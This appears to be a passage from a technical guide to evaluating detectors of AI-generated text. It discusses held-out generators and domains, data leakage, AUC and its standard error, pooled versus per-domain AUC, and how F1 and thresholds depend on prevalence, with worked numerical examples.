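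The same benchmark also tests detectors on outside data, but the training and test texts both include output from OpenAI's GPT family. The detectors are trained on question-and-answer texts by the same seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and tested on M4's Chinese texts by ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model.

*MAGE* has a similar weakness in its test on new domains and a new model, because the new model is GPT-4 and the training data include three earlier OpenAI models. El Attar and colleagues kept the test's human texts and added machine texts by GPT-5.6 Sol. Their classifier's AUC was 0.923 on GPT-4 and 0.843 on GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the AUC was 1.000 on news from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 0.758 on dialogue summaries. A perfect AUC from a simple classifier on a new domain and model is a good reason to check the formatting of the news texts.

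### New families and new domains

MAGE's eight test settings have shaped later work. The easiest trains a separate classifier for each domain on texts by a single model, GPT-J-6B. Three more mix all domains, all models or both. Two others leave out one model family or one domain at a time, and require seven and ten classifiers respectively. The last two test on the new datasets with GPT-4 text, first as written and then paraphrased.

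The best detector in 2023 was a fine-tuned Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs. Its AUC was 0.99 when it had trained on every domain and generator family, 0.95 on held-out families and 0.93 on held-out domains. New domains caused many more false positives than the small difference in AUC suggests. At the thresholds Li and colleagues used, the detector flagged 62% of human texts in the test on new domains and 17% in the test on new families.

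Human test texts still resemble the human texts in the training set when a generator family is left out of training, but not when a domain is left out, which probably explains most of this. In a left-out domain, the detector may still give most human texts lower scores than the machine texts, which keeps the AUC high, but all the scores can rise past the old threshold.

Han, Hong and colleagues (2026) reported the same problem three years later in *MD-ProTector*. Their detector, also called MD-ProTector, represents each class by eight reference points instead of one, so human reviews and human abstracts can both count as human without looking alike. They trained ten versions for held-out domains and seven for held-out families, and did the same for four rival methods. An ordinary classifier flagged 63% of human texts as AI-generated in held-out domains and 14% in the tests on held-out families.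 MD-ProTector reduced these rates to 39% and 4%. Despite this large improvement, it still flagged 86% of the human texts in ROCStories, a collection of short stories, when that domain was held out.

Han and colleagues report the plain mean over the ten or seven results, while *MAGE* reports weighted averages. The choice matters because the test sets differ in size. In Han and colleagues' data, OPT has 16,024 test texts and GLM has 1,838. For the ordinary classifier, the plain mean of the seven AUCs is 0.970, and weighting by the number of texts would give 0.964. The difference is small here, but the plain mean is better for judging performance on new families, because OPT is only one of seven examples, however many texts it has.

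El Attar and colleagues ran all four procedures on an updated version of the benchmark with 30 models, still in seven families. Their detector is a linear classifier that uses 284 measurable features of a text, such as the variety of its vocabulary and the frequency of each part of speech.

| Left out of training | Classifiers | Mean AUC | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained on the tested pair) | 70 | 0.988 | 0.845 |
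| The tested family | 7 | 0.957 | 0.624 |
| The tested domain | 10 | 0.964 | 0.800 |
| Both | 70 | 0.951 | 0.602 |

The AUC falls by less than 0.04 even when both the family and the domain are new. Macro-F1, which depends on the threshold, falls from 0.845 to 0.602. Across the 70 held-out pairs, macro-F1 ranges from 0.335 to 0.872, with a standard deviation of 0.138.

Macro-F1 is much lower on new families than on new domains, probably because of the makeup of the test sets. Macro-F1 tends to fall when machine texts are rare, even if the detector recognises each class as well as before. A test set for one family seems to contain many more human texts than machine texts, especially if the family is small. When both family and domain are left out of training, the average is always higher for families with more models: 0.683 for OPT (nine models), 0.673 for LLaMA (six), 0.637 for FLAN-T5 (five),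 0.593 for OpenAI and 0.574 for BigScience (three each), and 0.546 for GLM and 0.510 for EleutherAI (two each). The macro-F1 scores are therefore poor evidence about which families are hard to detect.

The differences between domains are more informative, because the domains have similar numbers of texts. The average is 0.811 on scientific writing and 0.433 on Wikipedia paragraphs. A developer could not have predicted a gap this large from the results on familiar pairs, where the same two domains average 0.852 and 0.785.

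### When the generator and the domain change together

Some studies train detectors on one collection and test them on another, as Baidya and colleagues did with their ChatGPT and Mistral-7B collections. The ChatGPT collection, HC3, takes its questions from several sources, while the Mistral-7B collection takes all of its questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum. Baidya and colleagues report that every type of detector lost 0.05 to 0.30 AUC, but their detailed results show a wider range, from 0.025 for RoBERTa to 0.33 for a random forest that uses simple text statistics.

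The generator and the domain change together here, and it isn't clear how new the domain is, since 69% of the HC3 questions also come from ELI5. Some human answers may appear in both collections.

Another experiment by Baidya and colleagues comes closer to separating the effects of generator and domain. They trained detectors on HC3 and tested them on answers to HC3 and ELI5 questions from five models that were not in the training data. RoBERTa's AUC was at least 0.976 for all five models on HC3 questions but only 0.858 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ELI5 questions, which supports their conclusion that the domain matters most. The results for BERT, a similar classifier, do not support it. For the three generators with published results, BERT's AUC changed by at most 0.041 when the questions changed and by up to 0.052 when only the generator changed, on HC3 questions. Each AUC is based on only 200 machine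 texts, so differences of this size are hard to tell apart.

The cleanest way to measure the domain's effect is to keep the generator fixed. *C-ReD* does this for Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, training a RoBERTa classifier on one domain and testing it on all five. Results outside the training domain varied, and classifiers trained on question-and-answer texts often transferred better than those trained on film reviews.

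### The direction of transfer

A held-out generator isn't always harder to detect than one in the training set. In *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one generator at a time and tested them on each of the others. At a 1% false positive rate, the MPU classifier trained on GPT4All essays caught 71% of GPT4All's essays, 95% of ChatGLM's and 8% of Claude's. An average over the held-out generators would hide the difference between ChatGLM and Claude.

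This design measures how well a detector trained on one generator's texts detects another's. Leaving out one generator can't measure that, because the training set mixes all the rest. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis, compared several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that classifiers trained on one generation transferred asymmetrically to others. In a comparison where the collections differed as well as the generators, Baidya and colleagues' random forest had an AUC of 0.783 when trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, and 0.634 the other way round.

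For someone who wants to predict performance on future models, training on newer models and testing on an older one is the wrong direction. Yet three of the four leave-one-generator-out runs do this if G1 to G4 are in order of release. A chronological version avoids it:

1. Train on G1 and test on G2.
2. Train on G1 and G2 and test on G3.
3. Train on G1, G2 and G3 and test on G4.

The last run is the same as the ordinary run that leaves out G4. Because there are only three results and the training set grows each time, this version gives a rough picture of how detector performance changes as new generators appear. It is still a useful check on an average that includes tests on old models.

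### Choosing settings without the held-out group

Removing G4 from the training set isn't enough if its texts still influence the choice of settings. Someone who trains twenty versions of a detector and keeps the one that does best on G4 has tuned it to G4, even though no version was trained on G4's texts.

Han and colleagues avoid this by removing the held-out group from the validation set too. They choose the version and the threshold on validation texts from the remaining groups, then keep both fixed for the test. The drawback is that this may select a version that has learned features specific to those groups.

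A stricter alternative holds out a second group for validation. With G4 reserved for the test, the evaluator trains on two of the other generators and validates on the third, repeating this until each of the three has been used for validation. The evaluator then does a final training run on G1, G2 and G3, using the settings with the best average validation result. Testing on each of the four generators in the invented table this way takes twelve extra runs per detector for every combination of settings, so trying five combinations would take 60 runs plus the four final ones.

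Li and colleagues found that a small amount of data from the new domain can restore much of a detector's lost performance. With 0.1% of in-domain data, their detector recognised more than 80% of the texts that a new model generated in new domains. This is useful to a magazine that can collect a few dozen of its own articles. But the domain is then no longer held out, so the result belongs in a separate row from results obtained without such data.

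### Other leaks

A leak is any route by which information about the held-out group reaches the detector before the test. One that is easy to miss is a human source text shared between the training and test sets. Most machine texts in *MAGE* continue the first 30 words of a human text, and in the example that El Attar and colleagues print, the machine version repeats that opening. If the versions by six generator families are in the training set and the seventh family's version is in the test set, the detector has already trained on the test text's opening words with the label "machine", which makes the seventh family look easier to detect. If the human original is in the test set instead, the same opening makes a false positive more likely. The leak can therefore raise or lower the AUC. Han and colleagues note that the links between related texts in *MAGE* are not available, so the leak is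 hard to rule out.

Training and test texts can also share a type of prompt. El Attar and colleagues used only continuations for both training and testing, so their main experiments include new domains and new model families but no new kind of prompt. They tested a different prompt separately, with texts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. A classifier trained on continuations by 30 models had an AUC of only 0.553 on direct replies by GPT, LLaMA and Mistral models. When they trained only on OpenAI and LLaMA models and dropped Mistral from the test, the AUC rose to 0.912. The choice of models therefore seems to matter more than the prompt, at least on this forum.

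Features can also leak information from the test set. One of the classifier's 284 features counts the words in a text that occur nowhere else in the same data split. Its value for a test text therefore depends on all the other test texts, which a teacher with a single essay wouldn't have. Removing this feature and two others in its group lowered macro-F1 from 0.832 to 0.689 when the classifier trained on all domains and families, so it would be worth repeating the experiment without the unique-word feature.

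### Zero-shot and public detectors

Zero-shot detectors need no training, so their AUCs stay the same whether or not the evaluator holds out generators or domains. In *MAGE*, DetectGPT's average AUC is 0.60 for both known and held-out model families. Zero-shot detectors can still fail to generalize, and the Waterloo thesis reports that Binoculars, a leading one, fails on newer models.

A zero-shot detector's results can still depend on whether its scoring model is related to the tested generator. DetectGPT's AUC was 0.92 when the scoring model was also the generator and no higher than 0.60 when the texts came from many models. A result counts as held out only if the scoring model comes from a different family than the generator.

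Zero-shot detectors also need labelled texts to set a threshold. A threshold set for a fixed false positive rate depends only on human texts, so leaving out a generator doesn't change it, but leaving out a domain means setting it on human texts from the other domains. Baidya and colleagues instead picked the best threshold for their perplexity detectors on the test texts, so their accuracies, between 82% and 89%, are somewhat optimistic. When a language model acts as a detector, any labelled examples in its prompt are training data and should come from outside the held-out generator or domain.

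Evaluators often don't know what public and commercial detectors were trained on. The safest test uses generators released after the detector version being tested and human texts that have never been online. Even then, the training data may include text from older models in the same family. If A and B were commercial products instead of classifiers trained for the comparison, A's lead of 0.060 to 0.090 on G4 might mean only that A's developer had trained on G4 and B's had not.

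This also limits what a comparison of released detectors can show about methods. In *C-ReD*, a RoBERTa detector's AUC on academic texts by GPT-4o rose from 0.501 as released to 0.957 after further training on the benchmark, with no change in method. To compare methods rather than training data, Han and colleagues used the same training texts, underlying language model and rules for choosing the version and threshold for all five of their methods. For deciding which product to buy, it makes more sense to test the detectors as sold, because the buyer gets the training data along with the method.

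## AUC within a pair and on pooled texts

Once a detector has scored the test texts, the evaluator can calculate an AUC for each cell of the results table, or pool the texts from all cells and calculate one AUC. The two approaches often give similar numbers, but they can rank detectors differently.

### Counting comparisons

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five human and five machine texts.

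| Class | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Machine | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

With m machine texts and n human texts, there are mn ways to compare one of each, and

AUC = (W + ½T) / mn

where W is the number of comparisons in which the machine text scores higher and T is the number of ties. The machine text at 0.30 outscores two human texts. The one at 0.40 outscores three and ties with a fourth, which counts as 3.5. The one at 0.60 outscores four, and the last two outscore all five. The total is 19.5 out of 25, so the AUC is 0.78.

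Published definitions often leave out ties. The paper *WaveDetect* (2026) describes AUC as the probability that a positive example ranks above a negative one. Taken literally, this definition would give 0.76 here, and it would give 0 instead of 0.5 for a detector that scored every text the same. Ties are common when a service rounds its scores or a classifier's probabilities cluster near 1. If rounding gives a score of 1.000 to every machine text and half the human ones, the AUC is 0.75, even if the unrounded scores separate the classes perfectly. Evaluators should use the least rounded scores they can get.

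AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. Both rates rise from 0 to 1. Each of the five human texts adds a strip 0.2 wide under the curve, and the strip's average height is the share of machine texts that outscore that human text, with ties counting half. From the highest-scoring human text to the lowest, the heights are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 3.9 = 0.78. The area always agrees with the count because both add up the same comparisons.

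With 500 texts per class there are 250,000 comparisons, but sorting the texts is enough. Rank all of them from the lowest score to the highest, give tied texts their average rank, and add up the ranks of the machine texts to get R. Then

AUC = (R − m(m+1)/2) / mn

In the example, R = 3 + 5.5 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 34.5. Subtracting 15 leaves 19.5, as before.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of machine authorship, or that 0.5 is a sensible threshold. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier had an AUC of 0.995 on texts unlike its training data, although its default threshold of 0.5 was badly wrong for them.

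AUC weights all parts of the ROC curve equally, including false positive rates that no school would accept. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa classifiers on one benchmark and tested them on others. One classifier had an AUC of 0.920 on academic texts but caught only 4% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Another had an AUC of 0.949 on peer reviews and caught 83% at the same false positive rate.

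AUC also doesn't depend on the proportion of texts that are machine-generated, provided the mix of texts within each class stays the same. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compared about 1.8 million machine texts with 5,261 human ones, then repeated the comparison with only 5,261 machine texts. The mean AUC changed by at most 0.001 for two of its three classifiers and by at most 0.018 for the third. An editor who rarely receives machine text can therefore use an AUC from a balanced test set.

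### AUC below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means human texts tend to score higher than machine texts. Values just below 0.5 may be due to chance. A much lower value often means someone has reversed the labels or the sign of the score, so the evaluator should check both before drawing conclusions about the detector.

Sometimes both are correct and the detector does rank texts the wrong way round. Baidya and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-14B to judge 200 answers from HC3. Its AUC was 0.669 without examples in the prompt and 0.315 with them. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the detector they call RoBERTa-Large had an AUC below 0.5 in all four domains, ranging from 0.335 on scientific abstracts to 0.465 on Yelp reviews.

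Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of a into 1 − a. Reporting 0.665 instead of 0.335 would be misleading, because someone using the detector on new texts doesn't have the labels needed to tell which direction works. The right direction can also differ between generators. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixed the direction of every score before testing eight zero-shot detectors on texts by eight generators. Average log-probability had an AUC of 0.028 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.783 on GPT-OSS-120B. Reversing it would give 0.972 on the smaller model and 0.217 on the larger one.

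Log-probability has a mean AUC of 0.427 over all eight generators. Choosing the better direction separately for each generator would raise it to 0.687 without improving the detector. The same choice would raise the average AUC of a detector that guesses from 0.5 to about 0.515 with 500 texts per class, and to about 0.557 with 33.

A fair comparison uses one direction, chosen from theory or validation data, for every cell. Changing the scale of the scores, unlike changing their direction, is nearly harmless. Baidya and colleagues converted perplexity to a scale from 0 to 1 in four ways and kept whichever had the highest AUC. Conversions that keep the texts in the same order can change the AUC only by creating or breaking ties.

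### The standard error of one AUC

In a cell with 500 texts per class, each text takes part in 500 of the 250,000 comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.0006 for an AUC of 0.90, about a seventeenth of the correct value.

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula in 1982, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*. For an AUC of A,

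SE = √{ [A(1−A) + (m−1)(Q₁−A²) + (n−1)(Q₂−A²)] / mn }

Q₁ = A/(2−A)

Q₂ = 2A²/(1+A)

Q₁ approximates the probability that two random machine texts both score higher than the same human text, and Q₂ the probability that one machine text scores higher than two random human texts. These terms account for each text appearing in many comparisons.

For A = 0.90 and 500 texts per class:

1. Q₁ = 0.90/1.10 = 0.8182 and Q₂ = 1.62/1.90 = 0.8526.
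2. Subtracting A² = 0.81 from each leaves 0.0082 and 0.0426.
3. The top of the fraction is 0.09 + 499 × 0.0082 + 499 × 0.0426, or about 25.4 without rounding in the earlier steps.
4. Dividing by 250,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0101.

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, here from 0.880 to 0.920. The same formula gives these standard errors for other cells:

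| AUC | 50 texts per class | 500 texts per class | 2,000 texts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the score distributions, which real detectors' scores may not follow. A bootstrap avoids this assumption by repeatedly resampling the test texts with replacement and recalculating the AUC each time. Tang and colleagues did this 2,000 times with 2,000 texts per class. For their detector, CPD, on the GEN benchmark, the AUC was 0.942, with a bootstrap interval of 0.934 to 0.949. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the same interval to three decimals.

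The formula and the bootstrap agreed less closely on another benchmark, HART. For Binoculars, with an AUC of 0.911, the bootstrap interval implies a standard error of about 0.0057, while the formula gives 0.0048. For CPD, with an AUC of 0.983, the formula's 0.0021 is larger than the bootstrap's 0.0018. Errors of this size rarely matter for a single cell, but a bootstrap takes little effort once the scores exist, so it is the better default.

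The formula can fail badly when the AUC is near 1. For an AUC of 0.995 with 50 texts per class, it gives an interval from 0.981 to 1.009, although an AUC can't exceed 1. Calculating the interval for log(A/(1−A)) and converting the ends back gives a more sensible, though still rough, interval from 0.922 to 0.9997. When the AUC is exactly 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero. A bootstrap has the same problem, because every resample of perfectly separated scores is also perfectly separated. The result may still depend on luck, since one unusually high-scoring human text would have lowered it. A perfect AUC should be reported with the number of texts and preferably checked on a larger test.

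Both methods also assume independent texts, so the evaluator should remove duplicates first. If each machine text comes from the same prompt as a human text, and some prompts raise the scores of both, the standard error will tend to be too large. Resampling whole prompts instead of separate texts corrects for this. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs, or the chance that the detector does worse on a new generator. Comparing two detectors on the same texts requires a different calculation because their errors are correlated.

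### What goes into a pooled AUC

A pooled AUC compares every machine text in the test set with every human text, including human texts from other domains. Write A_ab for the AUC calculated from pair a's machine texts and pair b's human texts. If pair a supplies a share uₐ of all machine texts and pair b supplies a share v_b of all human texts, a random comparison involves those two groups with probability uₐv_b. Therefore

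pooled AUC = Σₐ Σ_b uₐ v_b A_ab

The results table contains only the terms with a = b, which compare generated and human texts from the same pair. With twelve pairs of equal size, each with its own human texts, these terms have one twelfth of the weight in the pooled AUC. The other eleven twelfths come from comparing generated texts from one pair with human texts from another.

The smallest useful example has two pairs with two texts of each class.

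| | Human scores | Machine scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| Pair 2 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 1 |

Pair 2's machine texts all score above pair 1's human texts, so the AUC for that comparison is also 1. Pair 1's machine texts all score below pair 2's human texts, so that comparison has an AUC of 0. The pooled AUC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75, while the mean of the two per-pair AUCs is 1. The detector separates the classes perfectly within each pair, but no single threshold does so for both.

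### Pooling generators and pooling domains

Pooling the generators within one domain usually makes little difference to the AUC. If the generators all share the same human texts, with the same scores, the pooled AUC is exactly the average of their AUCs, weighted by their numbers of machine texts. Separate but similar sets of human texts give nearly the same result. In GEN, where each generator has about 250 human texts of its own, the pooled AUC differs from the unweighted mean over generators by at most 0.005 for the eight detectors that Tang and colleagues tested.

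Domains are more of a problem because human writing, and therefore its scores, varies between them. In *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026), average log-probability classified 64% of test texts correctly with one threshold for all domains and 84% with a separate threshold for each. Su and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test texts, which favours using more of them, and uneven numbers of human and machine texts within domains could add to the advantage. Still, a gap of nearly 20 points probably reflects real differences in score levels between domains.

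Such differences can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In the invented example, detector A has a mean AUC of 0.913 over the twelve cells and B has 0.891. Suppose A tends to give higher scores to reviews and lower scores to news, whether a human or an AI wrote them. A consists of four classifiers, one for each held-out generator. The table below gives A's AUC for each combination of domains, calculated separately for each classifier and then averaged.

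| A's machine texts | Human news | Human essays | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.934 | 0.866 | 0.620 |
| Essays | 0.964 | 0.919 | 0.725 |
| Reviews | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.886 |

The diagonal values are the averages from the original results, and the other six are new. The mean of all nine is 0.876, which is A's AUC when each classifier's domains are pooled. If B gives human texts the same range of scores in every domain, its pooled AUC stays at 0.891. In that case, A trails B by 0.015 on pooled texts, although it leads by 0.022 within pairs.

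The effect isn't always this large. Zhao and colleagues report both kinds of AUC for the same 32,000 texts, with equal numbers of human and machine texts in each domain. Binoculars has a mean AUC of 0.596 over the four domains and a pooled AUC of 0.590. The mean and pooled values are 0.517 and 0.507 for RoBERTa-ChatGPT, and 0.414 and 0.421 for RoBERTa-Large. But a pooled AUC can hide a detector's strengths even when it is close to the mean. The Rank detector comes only fifth on the pooled texts, although no other detector does better on scientific abstracts.

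### When pooling flatters a detector

A pooled AUC can also be too high. Suppose a detector can't tell human from machine writing at all, but gives every review a higher score than every news article. The test set has these texts:

| Domain | Human texts | Machine texts | AUC within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Reviews | 10 | 90 | 0.5 |

Most comparisons match a machine-written review with a human news article, and the review always wins.

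pooled AUC = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

The whole test set has 100 texts of each class, so checking its overall balance wouldn't reveal the problem. With equal numbers in each domain, the pooled AUC would be 0.5. *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes AUC as insensitive to class imbalance. This is true when the classes grow or shrink without changing their mix of domains, but not when the imbalance differs between domains. The paper avoids such differences in its training data by cutting each domain down to equal numbers of human and machine texts. Evaluators can do the same with a pooled test set, or keep every text and give the domains equal weight within each class.

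Equal numbers remove this source of error but don't guarantee that the pooled AUC will be lower than the mean of the per-domain AUCs. If a human text scores 1 and a machine text scores 4 in one domain, and a human text scores 3 and a machine text scores 2 in another, the per-domain AUCs are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, but the pooled AUC is 0.75.

### Choosing between them

The mean of the per-pair AUCs measures how well a detector ranks human and machine texts of the same kind. It suits a film magazine that receives only reviews and can set its threshold using its own writers' work. A pooled AUC suits a platform that receives many kinds of writing and applies one threshold to all of them, provided the test set has a similar mix. If the platform can recognise domains and set a threshold for each one, the per-pair mean suits it better.

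Even when the detector isn't told a text's domain, the evaluator has to choose which AUC to use. *C-ReD* gives its detectors neither the domain nor the generator, which is realistic. But an evaluator who then calculates an AUC for each domain uses the domain labels to decide which texts to compare. That AUC can be high even if the detector would need a different threshold in every domain.

Most comparisons should report the per-pair AUCs as the main result and give the pooled AUC next to their mean. A large gap between the mean and the pooled AUC may indicate that the same score means different things in different domains. The AUCs for each combination of domains, like those in A's table, show where the gap arises.

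When the evaluator holds out generators or domains from training, pooling can mix scores from different classifiers. Leaving out each of ten domains in turn produces ten classifiers, and a score of 0.8 from one may correspond to 0.6 from another. Shen and colleagues plotted the scores from ten such classifiers together, which is a reasonable way to show that many human texts received near-certain machine scores. A single AUC from those scores would be harder to interpret because it would mix differences between domains with differences between classifiers. Leaving out each of four generators in turn creates the same problem, since the four classifiers may share the same human test texts but score them differently. The evaluator should then pool the domains separately for each classifier and average the four AUCs. If each classifier has only one held-out domain, a pooled AUC for new domains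 requires a different design, in which a single classifier is tested on several domains that were all absent from its training data.

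## F1, thresholds and detection at a low false positive rate

AUC does not require a threshold, but the verdicts that teachers and editors act on do. F1 is the most common summary of those verdicts, but it is easy to misread because it depends on the make-up of the test set as well as on the detector.

### Precision, recall and prevalence

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. Recall is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, so it is another name for the true positive rate (TPR). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

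precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a high F1 requires both good precision and good recall. Dividing each count by the total number of texts brings in the prevalence p and the false positive rate (FPR):

F1 = 2p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR + p)

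We can compare a rule that flags every text with a detector that catches 80% of machine texts and flags 5% of human ones.

| Prevalence | Detector's precision | Detector's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Flagging every text makes the true and false positive rates both 1, so F1 is 2p/(1+p), where p is the fraction of texts that are AI-generated. On balanced data this is 0.667, so a detector with an F1 of 0.65 scores lower than flagging everything. When p is 0.9, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.947, which is higher than a fairly good detector's.

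Benchmarks often have a high prevalence of machine text because they collect several machine versions of each human text. The invented comparison has 6,000 machine texts and 1,500 human ones, a prevalence of 0.8. Flagging every text as machine-written would give an F1 of 0.889 there, higher than the 0.883 of the detector in the table. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) put the machine-written share of the original training data at 70.8% for MAGE and 97.1% for RAID. At those shares, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.83 and 0.985, respectively. They included this rule as a baseline, and on one of MAGE's out-of-domain tests it had a higher F1 than many of the detectors. When they drew samples of 5,000 texts from MAGE with machine shares from 1% to 100%, F1 rose with the machine share for every detector, while AUC hardly changed.

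*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) tests a classifier on 1.39 million texts, 26% of them machine-written. The classifier caught 88.2% of the machine texts but flagged 44.5% of the human ones, for an F1 of 0.562. With the same two rates, the formula gives an F1 of 0.76 on balanced data and 0.90 on data that is 84% machine-written, the share in another of the study's test sets.

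A reader can also work backwards. If a study of balanced data reports F1 and accuracy a (the share of all texts classified correctly), then

TPR = F1 × (1 − a) / (1 − F1)

FPR = TPR − 2a + 1

### The positive class and macro-F1

F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. At a prevalence of 0.9, the detector in the table has an F1 of 0.89 for machine text and 0.51 for human text, because only about a third of the texts it labels human were written by humans. Han and colleagues treat human text as the positive class, so an F1 from their study can't be compared with one from a study that treats machine text as positive.

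Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. For the same detector, it is 0.84, 0.87 and 0.70 at prevalences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The rule that flags everything gets a macro-F1 of only 0.33 on balanced data, but macro-F1 still depends on prevalence. Balanced accuracy, also called average recall, is the mean of the shares of machine and human texts classified correctly, so it doesn't depend on prevalence. At any prevalence, it is 0.875 for this detector and 0.5 for the rule that flags everything.

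### Averaging F1 over cells

There is more than one way to get a single F1 from a table of results. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) gives an example from ordinary text classification. The task is to find 15 relevant documents among 1,504, and the researchers split the data into four folds and test on each in turn.

| Fold | Relevant documents | True positives | False positives | F1 |
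|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |

The mean of the four F1 scores is 69%. Averaging precision and recall first and then calculating F1 gives 73%. Adding up the counts and calculating F1 once gives 58%. This last figure is low because F1 on summed counts is a weighted mean of the separate F1 scores, and fold 3, with its 13 false positives, gets the largest weight. Each fold's weight is its number of relevant documents plus its number of flagged ones.

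In a table of detector results, the same weighting can raise the overall F1 above the mean of the cells' F1 scores. Suppose the invented detector B catches 420 of G1's 500 news articles and 110 of G4's 500 reviews, and flags 25 of 500 human texts in each domain. Its F1 is 0.889 on the first cell and 0.346 on the second, so the mean is 0.618. Calculating F1 from the summed counts gives 0.671, because the second cell gets less weight when B flags few of G4's reviews.

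Forman and Scholz recommend computing F1 from summed counts as the least biased method, which suits folds because they are random parts of one dataset. Cells differ by design, so F1 should be averaged over pairs if the goal is to measure how a detector does on a typical pair. When cells share human texts, summing also counts each human false positive once for every generator. In the invented comparison, this gives the detector with an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate an F1 of 0.865, while counting each human text once gives 0.883.

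If a detector flags nothing in a cell, its precision is 0/0, so the cell has no F1 to average. Software may record a zero or silently skip the cell. In another of Forman and Scholz's examples, skipping raises the mean from 67% to 89%. The evaluator should record a zero, because skipping leaves out the detector's worst result.

### Ways to set a threshold

The ten texts from the AUC example show how much a detector's results depend on the threshold. The human texts scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.70, and the machine texts scored 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90.

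| Threshold | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.77 |

A common default threshold is 0.5, which makes sense only if the scores behave like probabilities. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts at this threshold. About half of those texts were novel excerpts, on which its AUC was 0.9999. At a threshold of 0.0032, it missed 0.2% of the excerpts and flagged about the same share of the human ones, so the poor result at 0.5 came from the threshold rather than the ranking. The open RoBERTa classifier had the opposite problem. It flagged 95% of human texts at 0.5, yet its F1 on balanced data would still be about 0.67.

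The Youden index, which W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, is TPR − FPR. Many studies use the threshold that maximises it, which also maximises balanced accuracy. All four thresholds in the table tie for the highest Youden index, 0.4, although one flags no human texts and another flags three out of five. F1 is highest for the threshold that flags the most texts.

At the equal error rate threshold, the share of machine texts the detector misses equals the share of human texts it flags. No threshold in the example does this exactly. At a threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate is 0.2 and the miss rate is 0.4, while at 0.35 the false positive rate is 0.4 and the miss rate is 0.2. This rule treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but few users do. For example, a school would usually rather miss several machine-written essays than accuse one innocent student.

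The last common rule is to fix the false positive rate in advance, for example at 1%, and accept whatever true positive rate results. Whichever rule they use, evaluators should choose the threshold using validation texts, not test texts.

### When AUC and F1 disagree

Zhao and colleagues used the Youden rule to fit the thresholds to the test texts. Their benchmark has 16,000 human and 16,000 machine texts, so the formulas for balanced data recover the two rates. Ranks among the 14 detectors are in brackets.

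| Detector | AUC | F1 | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.742 (1) | 0.626 (14) | 0.625 (3) | 63% | 38% |
| LogRank | 0.621 (4) | 0.703 (1) | 0.656 (1) | 81% | 50% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.421 (14) | 0.665 (8) | 0.505 (14) | 98% | 97% |

DetectGPT ranks first on AUC but last on F1, and it flags the fewest human texts of these three. LogRank, a zero-shot detector similar to Rank, has the best F1 but flags half of all human texts. RoBERTa-Large flags nearly every text, and its F1 is what any detector would get by doing that.

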